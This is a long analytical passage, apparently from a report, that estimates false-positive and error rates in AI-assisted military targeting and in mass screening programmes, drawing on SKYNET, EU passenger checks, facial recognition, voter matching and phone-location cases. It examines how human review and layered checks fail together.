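Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The reviewer who catches 50% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct recommendations has a *d′* of about 1.6. An army could order this reviewer to be more suspicious, but at the same *d′*, catching 90% of the errors would mean rejecting 36% of the correct recommendations. About 7% of the approvals would then be wrong. Catching 90% while wrongly rejecting only 5% takes a *d′* of 2.9. An order cannot raise *d′* to that level, which probably requires better evidence or more time.

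*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how suspicious a reviewing officer should be, based on how often the recommendations are right and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that approving a wrong strike is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If 31% of the recommendations are wrong, the officer should approve a strike only if their own evidence favors it by at least 4.5 to 1. If only 1% are wrong, the officer should reject a strike only if that evidence points to an error by at least about 10 to 1. An officer who has heard that the system is 99% accurate therefore has good reason to dismiss most doubts, and will approve many wrong strikes if the claim is false.

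A single catch rate may not show which errors the reviewer can detect. For example, an officer might have a good file on each man's role but no new information about the phone or the location. If the officer catches 90% of the role errors but rejects recommendations with the other errors only 5% of the time, the same rate as for correct ones, the overall catch rate is 32%, and 24% of the approvals are wrong.

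Published rates may also cover only some of the cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures how often people accept correct and incorrect advice from an AI, but only where their own first judgement differed from it. Suppose a reviewer's first judgement differs from 60% of the wrong recommendations, and the reviewer keeps to it half the time. The reviewer then catches 50% of the wrong recommendations they first disagreed with, but only 30% of all wrong recommendations. The formula needs the 30% figure.

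### When checks fail together

Engineers who design safety systems learned long ago not to assume that backups fail independently. Two pumps may both stop because the same flood reached them. A simple way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which splits the failures of each part into those it has alone and those with a common cause. If each part fails with probability *Q*, and a fraction *β* of its failures come from the common cause, the chance that both fail is:

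**βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²**

Suppose two checks each miss 1% of errors. If they are independent, both miss about one error in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause that makes both fail, that cause alone produces ten joint misses in 10,000. The remaining misses coincide by chance about 0.8 times in 10,000, so the total is 10.8, about eleven times as many as with independent checks.

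Adding a third check with the same common cause only lowers the total from 10.8 to 10 in 10,000. Three independent checks would lower it to one in a million.

In an identification chain, a merged record may be the common cause of errors by the software, the analyst and the approving officer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that two checkers with different error rates both accept the same false claim. It is the product of their error rates plus a term that grows with the correlation between their errors. If one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both accept 0.5% when their errors are independent and at most 5% when their errors overlap completely. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the independent figure.

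That is close to the correlations they measured between language models. They had 15 models judge true and false statements, and tested whether pairing models from different families helped. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the two models made more difference than whether they came from different families.

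Larger panels also make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although some of the models may have seen answers in training.

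A buyer also cannot assume that two systems make independent errors because different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. None of these studies tested targeting software, but two targeting programs that read the same intercepted calls have an even more obvious common source of error.

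Full agreement can be a sign that something is wrong. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated how far a jury should trust witnesses who all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. They assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, and that the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up. They also assumed that one line-up in 100 is biased, for example because the suspect stands out, and that a witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

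On these figures, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and then falls. With ten it is about 59%, because so many witnesses with poor memories are unlikely to agree unless something is wrong with the line-up. Gunn and colleagues mention an ancient Jewish rule under which a defendant was acquitted if all the judges found him guilty.

The same caution applies to a second reviewer. Suppose two officers each catch half of the army's wrong recommendations and wrongly reject 5% of the correct ones. If they judge independently, 11% of the final approvals are wrong, down from 19% with one officer. But if they read the same file, the second may catch only a tenth of the errors that the first one missed, which leaves 18% of approvals wrong. The second review then barely reduces the error rate, and it still rejects 5% of the remaining correct recommendations.

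### Lower thresholds and longer lists

An army that runs short of targets can lower the threshold and accept more false positives. Suppose this raises the first program's detection rate from 90% to 95% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. It flags 500 more fighters and 19,800 more innocent people. The share of innocent people on the whole list rises from 52% to 76%, but this average understates the harm of the change, because almost 98% of the newly flagged people are innocent.

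These errors then pass into the rest of the chain. Suppose the army lowers its threshold until it has 20,000 recommendations instead of 10,000, and only 60% of the added men are fighters, compared with 90% of the original ones. Fighters then make up 75% of the longer list. If the phone and location steps are as reliable as before, 43% of the recommendations are wrong. Doubling the list has raised the number of wrong recommendations from 3,115 to 8,525.

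A longer list of recommendations contains more mistakes even when the error rate stays the same. If all 20,000 recommendations were as accurate as the original ones, 31% would still be wrong, but that would be 6,230 recommendations. If an army reports only the percentage, readers will not see the increase.

The reviewers' workload also doubles. On the original list, officers who caught half of the errors approved about 1,560 wrong recommendations. At the same catch rate, they approve about 4,260 on the new list, which is longer and has a higher share of errors. If they have half as much time per case and their catch rate drops to 25%, they approve about 6,390, four times the original number, and 37% of their approvals are wrong. Correct approvals also rise, from about 6,540 to 10,900, so an army that counted only the fighters it found would record the change as an improvement.

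## What mass screening programmes show about false alarms

Intelligence agencies, border police, election officials and city police forces also screen large populations. Some of their programmes have produced real figures, whereas the worked examples above used invented ones. The most useful figures come from programmes in which somebody checked the flags afterwards and measured what share of the flags were wrong.

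### Fifty-five million phones

In 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to use phone records to find couriers in Pakistan who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The Intercept published the NSA's slides about the experiment, *SKYNET* (2012), as *SKYNET* (2015).

The software examined about 55 million selectors (here, phone and SIM numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It calculated 80 features of each one's behaviour, such as the average number of incoming calls per day and the number of cell towers used. Couriers travelled more than most people, and the software used the numbers of seven known couriers to learn what else set them apart.

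The analysts withheld one of the seven couriers, trained the software on the other six and on 100,000 random selectors, and tested whether it could find the missing one. They repeated this for each courier. With the threshold low enough to catch half of the couriers, their first method flagged at least 20% of ordinary phones. A random forest, which pools the votes of many simple decision trees, reduced this to 0.18%. When the analysts added numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008%.

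At a false alarm rate of 0.18%, about 99,000 of the 55 million phones would be wrongly flagged, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* pointed out. At 0.008%, 4,400 would be. Both figures are projections, not counts of people the NSA flagged. Nobody knew how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the more accurate version would find 500 of them and flag 4,400 other phones, so about 90% of its flags would be wrong. Half of its flags would be right only if there were 8,800 couriers.

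The rates are uncertain because they are based on small counts. The 50% detection rate comes from seven couriers, and the 0.008% rate comes from eight phones out of 100,000 tested. For the extra training data, the analysts had kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, so they also trained the software on their idea of a courier.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the NSA's methods were "ridiculously optimistic". His main objection was that the software's error rates were worthless if the agency had trained and tested it on the same records. The NSA avoided this mistake with the couriers by withholding each one before the test, but it may have made it with the ordinary phones. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the software had already been trained on all the ordinary records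 when it was tested on the missing courier. It could then have learned that those phones were harmless, and it would wrongly flag a larger share of the millions it had not been trained on than it did in the test.

Others thought the critics had misread the program's purpose. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* notes that Martin Robbins of The Guardian disputed the accounts in The Intercept and Ars Technica. The slides rank phones for analysts to investigate, and the NSA called its results preliminary. An agency also has a reason to leave a courier alive, since following him may lead to the person he works for. No public evidence shows that anyone died because of a SKYNET score, but Popular Science cautions that outsiders do not know what the NSA did with the output.

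If analysts read only the top of the ranking, the 4,400 matters less than the share of wrong names among the first few hundred. The NSA reported that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. But a monitored phone does not necessarily belong to a courier, and the slides include no results from any check on the other 479.

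Among the phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was a phone the NSA attributed to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A reporter who travels to meet insurgents can look much like a courier in phone records. The NSA also labelled him a member of al-Qaeda on its slide, which he has denied. An analyst who looked up his name to check the score would have found that label and might well have taken it as confirmation.

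### Air passengers and the check by hand

Officials have counted both the flags raised by screening air passengers in Europe and the results of the human checks that follow. Airlines send the booking records of passengers on flights into and out of the European Union to a national unit in each country. Software compares the records with police databases and with patterns authorities associate with serious crime, such as an oddly long and expensive route. Staff must then review each flag by hand before passing it to the police or another authority.

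A staff document from the European Commission (2020) gives the percentages, which come to the following for every million passengers:

| Year | Flagged by software | Passed on after the check | Share of flags dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,500 | 400 | 84% |
| 2019 | 5,900 | 1,100 | 81% |

The software flagged fewer than 1% of passengers, but closer review ruled out about four in five of them. In case C-817/19, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) said that "at least five out of six" hits were wrong in 2018 and 2019, which is accurate for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019.

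One cause of false alarms is people sharing a name, as in record matching. The European Commission's *On the review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) suggested that airlines might have to collect every passenger's date of birth. The law also lets the national units keep a record of a false hit, so that the same traveller does not set off the same alarm on the next flight.

The Court accepted the programme despite the false alarms, but said that its suitability "essentially depends" on the manual check working properly. The published figures cannot show whether it does, because staff who rejected four in five hits at random would produce the same percentages as staff who rejected exactly the right ones. Testing the check would require following up the passengers whose hits staff passed on and a sample of those whose hits they rejected. The Commission also warned that the national statistics were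 not standardised enough for "hard quantitative analysis".

The output of such a system can also change a lot from one year to the next. Between 2018 and 2019, the share of passengers flagged more than doubled, while the share of hits that passed the check stayed almost the same, so the number of dropped hits per million passengers rose from 2,100 to 4,800.

### Voters and terrorism suspects

American election officials have used matching software to look for people registered to vote in two states. The best-known programme, Crosscheck, which Kansas ran for other states, compared first names, last names and dates of birth. Two different people will sometimes share all three when the files hold tens of millions of voters.

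In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) measured the effect using the partial Social Security numbers in some states' voter files. They examined a proposal to cancel the older of two registrations whenever the name and birth date matched, and found that it could have blocked about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. They estimated that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice in 2012, but thought the true rate might be lower because clerks sometimes record a vote under the wrong person's name.

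Most of those 300 votes would not have come from mistaken identity. Someone who moves to another state and registers there often stays on the old list, so a match can correctly link two records of one person who votes only once. As with the relatives of fighters, the error lies in what is inferred from a correct identification.

SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status, can also flag people wrongly, because federal files can be out of date for those who became citizens after they were first recorded. The US government expanded SAVE in 2025 so that states could run their whole voter lists through it. That October, the Texas secretary of state announced that it had flagged 2,724 "potential noncitizens" among more than 18 million registered voters, or about one in 6,600. County officials had to check the names, and those in Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about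 a quarter of the 97 voters on their list had already given the state proof of citizenship.

The true share of wrong flags could be higher than a quarter. Texas counties write to voters whose citizenship is in doubt and cancel the registration of anyone who does not answer within 30 days, so a citizen who overlooks the letter looks the same in the records as a non-citizen.

Terrorist watchlists caused the same difficulty at airports and borders. *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (US Government Accountability Office, 2006) reports that agencies had sent tens of thousands of possible matches to the government's Terrorist Screening Center since late 2003. About half were misidentifications, mostly of people whose names resembled one on the list. The center could find these errors because it had more information about the listed people than the officer at the airport did. US authorities later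 began collecting each air passenger's full name, date of birth and sex before the flight, which gave the software more details to compare.

The American share of wrong flags, one half, is much lower than the European share of four fifths, but the two are hard to compare because officers had already dismissed some American matches before anyone called the center. The American software's own share of wrong flags was probably higher than one half.

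### Faces on London's streets

Some mass screening produces very few false alarms. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses live facial recognition, in which software checks the face of everyone who passes a camera against a watchlist. If a match scores above a threshold, 0.64 according to Biometric Update's *London police tout success of FRT*, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide what to do.

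The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, in which cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, a false-positive rate of about 0.0003%. The deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were wrong. The force's later *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts for 2025, also from more than three million faces.

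The technology did worse at Oxford Circus in 2020, when it scanned 8,600 people and produced eight matches, only one of them correct, according to The Verge's *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. The false-positive rate was 0.08%, roughly 250 times the recent one. A single day is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

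The Met also raises its chances of a match by sending cameras to areas with more crime, where more passers-by are likely to be on the list. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The false-positive rate was about as low as on the Met's streets, but at the Met's rate of arrests, the same number of faces would have led to about 160. The false-positive rate alone would not have revealed this difference, whatever its cause.

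Every alert also leads to a check that uses evidence the software did not have. The officer can look at the person, ask for a name and see identity documents. The Met reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If officers did not stop the four because they saw that the faces did not match, then they caught four of the ten errors by looking alone and the other six only by talking to the person. Ten cases are far too few to give a reliable catch rate, but they suggest that an officer who could only compare two pictures on a screen would have missed several of these errors.

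The errors may fall unevenly even though the total is low. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and the Met replied that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18 if half of those scanned were Black, and about one time in 600 if 30% were. The makeup of the watchlist may matter too, since a false alert requires a resemblance to somebody on it.

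People also disagree about what counts as a correct alert. Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The Met's watchlists also include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may want to check. The software can correctly identify such a person even if that person has committed no new offence. An army would have the same problem if it counted every correctly recognised face as a success and its list included people it had no lawful reason to attack.

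The Met's figures leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, so they do not show how many suspects the system missed as a result of keeping false alerts low.

### How the size of the database matters

London's watchlists hold thousands of faces, while a national database may hold tens of millions. A longer list produces more chance matches, whether it contains faces or names.

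The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition software, has tested searches of databases of up to 12 million people. If the software compares a face with each entry separately, and *f* is the chance that any one comparison gives a false match, the chance of at least one false match in a database of *N* people is:

**1 − (1 − f)^N**

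Suppose that *f* is one in ten million, an invented figure. For a person who is not in the database, the results are:

| People in the database | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% |
| 12,000,000 | 70% |

As long as the chance of a false match is small, it grows almost in proportion to the size of the database. NIST has found this pattern in many of the programs it tests. Some developers avoid it by adjusting the scores to the size of the database. This keeps false matches roughly level, but a match in a larger database then requires a closer resemblance, so a true match with a poor photograph may be missed.

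By the same arithmetic, a short watchlist spares the Met many false alerts. If the list held 10,000 faces throughout the year, three million passers-by meant 30 billion comparisons, of which about one in three billion gave a false alert. With the same software and threshold, a list of ten million faces would have produced about 10,000 false alerts instead of ten. Spending five minutes with each of those people would have taken officers away from a good deal of other work.

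The last row of the table describes the situation of an army that searches a whole population's photographs for one unknown face. The army will nearly always find somebody who looks similar, so the similarity by itself is weak evidence that the person it wants is in the database at all.

### A second test that works differently

Doctors who screen large numbers of people for a rare disease usually treat a positive result as a reason for another test.

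American laboratories, for example, test for HIV in up to three steps. The first test reacts to HIV antibodies or to a protein from the virus. If it is positive, they use a second test that identifies the type of HIV antibody. If the two disagree, they look for the virus's genetic material.

Suppose a clinic tests 100,000 people, of whom 100 are infected. (These figures are invented too.) The screening test finds all 100 and wrongly flags 200 others. The follow-up test confirms 98 of the infected people and wrongly confirms two of the 200 (1%), so the share of positive results that are wrong drops from 67% to 2%. The two infected people whom the follow-up test missed go on to the genetic test, so they are not cleared by default when the first two tests disagree.

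Repeating the screening test would do much less. A false positive may come from a laboratory mistake, which a repeat will probably correct, or from something in the patient's blood that will cause the same reaction again. If half of the 200 false positives come from the patient's blood, a repeat leaves 100 of them alongside the 100 true cases, so half of the positive results are still wrong.

Laboratories and border officers also have time to check. A patient can wait for the result and give more blood if the sample is spoiled, and a border officer can hold a traveller for an hour while someone looks up a date of birth. The closest military equivalent would be to keep watching a suspect while analysts look for a different kind of evidence, but this takes aircraft and staff and risks losing track of the suspect.

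### Errors that stay out of the count

Unlike the files on mistaken airstrikes, the records of all these programmes except SKYNET include the cases where nothing went wrong. The European figures include the total number of passengers, and the Met's include the total number of faces scanned. Both also count the flags that a check did not confirm.

The Terrorist Screening Center could tell whether a traveller was the person on the list, but a correct match did not prove that the person belonged there. In 2005 police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was on the no-fly list. The match was correct, but she was on the list because an FBI agent had filled in a form wrongly. A court established this only after a lawsuit that lasted until 2014. In the center's statistics, a case like hers would have counted as a correct identification.

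The people in these records also survived the mistake, so they could help to correct it. The six Londoners could explain who they were, a voter can send in a naturalisation certificate, and Ibrahim could sue. Someone an army kills by mistake can't do any of this, and relatives who could have identified the body may have died in the same strike. Unless someone else investigates, the death stays recorded under whatever description the army gave the target beforehand. Ars Technica cites estimates that American drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. The US government, which had chosen the targets, classified most of the dead as "extremists".

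## When a phone or an address stands in for a person

An army or a police force that has identified a suspect still has to find him, usually through a *location proxy*: a phone, a car or an address whose position stands in for his. The proxy leads to the right person only if three assumptions hold:

- The phone or address is really his.
- Its measured position is correct.
- He is still there.

If the person being tracked has sold his phone, even a perfect measurement leads to the buyer. If he still has the phone but the measurement is 100 metres out, it leads to a neighbour. If the measurement was right but is now an hour old, he may have gone out and left his family at home. An accuracy figure such as "within 20 metres" covers only the second of these errors.

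### Finding the phone

A phone's GPS receiver works out its position from the timing of satellite signals. This works very well with a clear view of the sky, and *Significant acceleration of emergency response using smartphone geolocation data* gives a worldwide average accuracy of 2 metres. Walls and tall buildings block or reflect the signals. *Toward Structural Health Monitoring with the MyShake Smartphone Network* cites a 2019 test in which a quarter of the positions were more than 29 metres off horizontally and a quarter were more than 11 metres off in height, which is three or four storeys.

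Indoors, phones depend more on Wi-Fi. Google keeps a database of the places where phones have picked up each router's signal. To locate a phone, software looks up the routers in range and estimates the distance to each from its signal strength. *Assessment of Android Network Positioning as an Alternate Source for Robust PNT* (Chun, Spagnolli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this method, which also uses cell towers, on drives around Denver. The average error was 96 metres in urban and suburban areas and 185 metres on the highway, where the phone detected fewer routers. In the emergency-response study, the average error for Wi-Fi was only 7 metres, so accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the conditions.

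A phone company can also estimate a phone's position from the towers it connects to. A single tower shows only that the phone is somewhere in that tower's coverage area, but signals from several towers narrow this down. The emergency-response study reports an average accuracy of 214 metres for network-based location, with large differences between countries. Chun and colleagues cite earlier tests in which errors exceeded a kilometre when phones used towers alone.

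Advertising data contains the phone's own estimate of its position, which apps send to advertising companies along with an identifier for the device. Brokers then sell the records. The position can be no more accurate than the phone's estimate, and it is less accurate if the app has access only to an approximate location. The records don't include a name, so a buyer has to infer who owns the phone, for example from where it is at night. That may identify a household without showing which member carries the phone.

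To see what these errors mean in a dense city, suppose that each building stands on a plot of 20 by 20 metres.

| Measurement | Error | Plots in a circle of that radius |
|---|---|---|
| GPS, average | 2 m | 1 |
| GPS, three quarters of positions | 29 m | 7 |
| Wi-Fi and towers, urban and suburban average | 96 m | 72 |
| Mobile network, average | 214 m | 360 |
| Towers alone, poor result | 1,000 m | 7,900 |

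Even in the first row, a single plot may hold a block of flats.

### When the stated accuracy is wrong

Phones usually report an accuracy figure with each position. On Android, it is the radius of a circle that should contain the phone 68% of the time, so even if the figure is right, the phone will be outside the circle about one time in three. In the Denver tests, the circle contained the phone 62.5% of the time online and 66% offline, close to the stated 68%. Google's circles were much less reliable on older networks, containing the true position only 38% of the time on 3G and 33% on 2G, according to a study cited in a brief to the US Supreme Court by the Innocence Project (2026), an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people.

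The accuracy a phone reports can sometimes be badly wrong. Chun and colleagues drove two home routers to a canyon where phones could pick up no other Wi-Fi or tower signals. A phone there reported one router's old location, with a stated accuracy of 20 metres, although the phone was about 12 kilometres away. They consider such an error very unlikely where many routers are in range. It could be more likely in a ruined district with few working routers, some of them brought by displaced families.

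False satellite signals caused the opposite problem. When Chun and colleagues imitated every satellite signal the phones could use, the Wi-Fi position mostly stayed correct. But the combined position, which almost all Android apps use, followed the false signals and was wrong by an average of 1.9 kilometres on one phone and 2.7 kilometres on the other. Advertising data collected near an army transmitting such signals would probably contain the same kind of error.

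### Tower data in Gaza

In October 2023 Israeli officers showed journalists a system that tracked more than a million phones to see how many people had left northern Gaza. It divided the territory into 620 sections and coloured each one by how fully its residents had evacuated. Human Rights Watch assessed the system and concluded that cell tower data was unlikely to show precisely where phones were. Israel had cut the power lines and Gaza's only power station had shut down, so people struggled to charge their phones. The war had also badly damaged the telephone network. When the nearest tower isn't working, a phone may connect to a more distant one, which makes its position harder to estimate.

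Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres, so the average section was less than 800 metres across. An error of more than a kilometre, like those in the earlier tower-only tests, would often put a phone in the wrong section.

Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) has no measurements of the Israeli system's errors and could not establish what other intelligence the army combined with the phone data. The army had not answered Human Rights Watch's questions. An army may also have better equipment than a phone company, such as receivers on aircraft. Human Rights Watch considers GPS data alone too inaccurate for precision attacks. That seems too strong for a phone in the open, given an average accuracy of 2 metres, but it is reasonable for locating a man in a block of flats.

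### Whose phone it is

Better receivers do not make it more certain that a phone identifier leads to the right person. "The suspect's phone" can mean a phone number, a SIM card, a handset or an online account, and each has its own identifier. If a suspect moves his SIM card to a new handset and gives the old one to his son, the number leads to the father and the old handset to the son. If he sells the SIM card and keeps the handset, the number leads to the buyer. Phone companies also reissue numbers that customers have given up, so an old entry in an intelligence file may lead to someone who has never met the suspect.

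War makes people change phone numbers and devices more often. Human Rights Watch calls a phone an unreliable proxy for a person partly because people in conflict zones may have to switch when they suddenly lose access to a network or handset. People are also likely to share where phones are scarce. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before October 2023, or roughly one for every two residents. Many of the residents without one were children, but some people probably used a relative's phone.

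Changing phones may also make a person look suspicious. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 book by the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit that includes repeated changes of phone or address among the things that could raise a person's suspicion score. Displaced civilians change both, so the people whose phones are hardest to link to them may also be more likely to end up on the list. Errors about a person's role and errors about their location would then not be independent.

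Even people who own a phone do not always have it with them. *Using GPS-enabled cell phones to track the travel patterns of adolescents* followed 15 teenagers who had agreed to carry a phone for research. They were without their phones on eight of a possible 100 days of tracking, and one girl who could not take hers to school accounted for five of those days. Fifteen teenagers are a poor guide to adults in a war, but a few people probably account for most of the absences among adults too. An average of 8% may combine many people who always carry their phones with a few who regularly leave them at home.

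An army can test the link between a phone and a person by listening to a call and comparing the voice, or by watching who carries the phone. Confirming that the phone is still transmitting from the expected house does not show who has it.

### When the location is an hour old

Suppose that people stay at a certain kind of place for three hours on average and leave at a constant rate. Three hours is 180 minutes, so in any given minute about one in 180 of those present will leave. After an hour the share still there is (179/180)^60, or about 72%. More generally, if the average stay is *T*, the chance that someone is still there after a time *t* is:

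**e^(−t/T)**

| Age of the location | Chance he is still there |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 72% |
| 3 hours | 37% |
| 6 hours | 14% |

How often an old location is still right depends heavily on the kind of place. An hour-old location is still right only 14% of the time at a shop where people stay for half an hour on average, but 89% of the time at a workplace where they stay for nine hours on average.

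People do not leave at a constant rate, and some come back. A man who is asleep at home at 2 a.m. will probably still be there at 5 a.m. but may well be out by 10. An army that knows his habits can predict where he is better than the formula can, if the war has not changed those habits.

The other two assumptions reduce the chance further. If the phone is his in 90% of cases, and the measurement identifies the right building in 90% of those, then all three assumptions hold for an hour-old location in only 58% of cases (90% × 90% × 72%).

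A longer review also makes the location data older. If officers spend another half hour checking the man's identity, the chance that he is still there drops from 72% to 61%, unless somebody checks the location again at the end.

### Two men in Google's records

Police in Avondale, Arizona, arrested 23-year-old Jorge Molina for murder in December 2018. Somebody in a white Honda had shot a man cycling home from work. When the police ran out of leads, they obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify the devices in a certain area at a certain time. Google gave them four accounts, including one belonging to Molina, who owned a white Honda. According to Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder*, a detective told him that police knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene.

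Molina had been at home, two miles from the shooting. A friend had said goodbye to him there a minute before it happened, and Uber receipts supported the friend's account. Molina's lawsuit says his stepfather had been using one of his old phones, which was still logged in to his accounts. The location data was probably accurate, but the police attributed it to the wrong man.

Molina's stepfather often drove the Honda, so one person could have had both the phone and the car without Molina being there. The car was therefore not a second, independent piece of evidence, although it seemed to be. It showed that the phone's user was probably connected with Molina's household, but did not help to tell its members apart.

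The lawsuit also alleges that police had known for months that Google's records sometimes showed Molina in two places at once. On one date, a device logged in to his account was at the retirement community where his mother worked while someone used his debit card at a shop across town. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job. Prosecutors never charged him, and police in California later arrested the stepfather in connection with the killing.

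Zachary McCoy's phone correctly showed where he was, but police in Gainesville, Florida, wrongly treated his presence near a burgled house as a sign of guilt. Google's data showed him passing the house three times in an hour because he was cycling around his neighbourhood with an exercise app running. Google told him about the police request, and his lawyer fought the warrant. The Markup (2020) reported that police did not pursue the case against him, and he was not arrested.

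The second assumption can fail in these searches too. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia drew a circle with a radius of 150 metres around the bank. One phone in Google's results had an accuracy circle with a radius of 387 metres, which covered homes, a hotel and a residence for the elderly. The phone's owner may therefore have been nowhere near the bank.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in that case, *Chatrie v. United States*, that constitutional privacy protections cover a phone's location records, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had been reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The ruling may reduce the number of innocent people whose records police collect. But a valid warrant could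 still have led the Avondale police to Molina, because the records would not have shown who was using the phone.

Nobody knows how many such mistakes there have been. The Innocence Project notes that courts often seal these warrants.

### Addresses with a score

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software called ELITE, made by the American company Palantir, that shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described the software in January 2026 from internal ICE material and an official's testimony, and 404 Media later published a version of the manual in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*.

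The score runs from 0 to 100 and indicates how likely the person is to be currently at the address. Biometric Update reports that officers use it to decide whether an address is worth a visit. 404 Media, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that the score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, and that the guide's examples include 98.95 and 77.25.

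If those scores were probabilities, officers who visited 1,000 addresses with a score of 77.25 would go to the wrong place about 228 times, compared with about ten times for addresses with a score of 98.95. But a score calculated from the source and age of a record is not necessarily a probability. ICE could test it by visiting a sample of addresses and checking whether people with scores near 77 were there about 77% of the time. Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan (2026), in *From Records to Raids*, say there is no public information about the system's accuracy or about how humans review its output.

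Federal privacy law might provide a check on ELITE. If the system counts as a "matching program" under that law, the government must notify people and let them verify their information before acting against them. It is unclear whether the law applies. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, describes the output as "normalized address data" and does not classify the system as high-impact, which exempts it from stricter oversight.

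The best evidence of how officers use ELITE comes from a lawsuit over warrantless arrests in Oregon. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that ICE detained the woman who brought the case in Woodburn on October 30, 2025. Officers testified that the app plotted people with an "immigration nexus", a term that could include legal immigrants who had become citizens. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the judge highlighted testimony that the app's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate".

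In Woodburn, officers watched a man get into a white van and looked up its number plate. The registered owner was on a target list, so they followed the van without confirming who was driving. The van stood in for its owner, as the Honda had for Molina. During the arrests, another officer photographed the woman and ran her picture through a face recognition app, which returned a "similar person" on the first search and somebody else on the second.

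The court record shows that officers used ELITE to plan these operations and followed a vehicle whose driver they had not identified. In a preliminary ruling, the judge found that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests. Neither the testimony nor the published score shows how often addresses are wrong. A wrong address with a high score could plausibly have sent officers into the wrong home, but officers also made that mistake before they had such software. Linking a particular raid to the score would require a record of what the officers saw on the screen and what else they knew.

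### What a precise location leaves out

A map coordinate with six decimal places distinguishes points about ten centimetres apart. Software can print all six decimal places whether the position came from GPS or from a distant tower, and they don't indicate whose phone it is. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that a phone belongs to a wanted man, and GPS then locates it to within two metres. There is still a 40% chance that the phone belongs to someone else. If the approving officer sees the coordinate on a map while the analyst's doubt is left in a file, the identification will look much more certain than it is.

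A correct location also does not show who else is there. Tracking one phone does not detect people without phones, and counting all the phones in a district gives only a rough idea of how many people remain. Human Rights Watch found data online that resembled the data in the Israeli evacuation system and contained population figures matching a ten-year-old census. It warned that such tools could lead commanders to believe wrongly that few civilians were left in an area.

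Suppose 1,000 people with 500 phones lived in a district, and the system now detects 50 phones. The district would appear to have lost 90% of its residents, leaving 100. But if only 40% of the phones still there have power and a signal, 125 phones and about 250 people remain.

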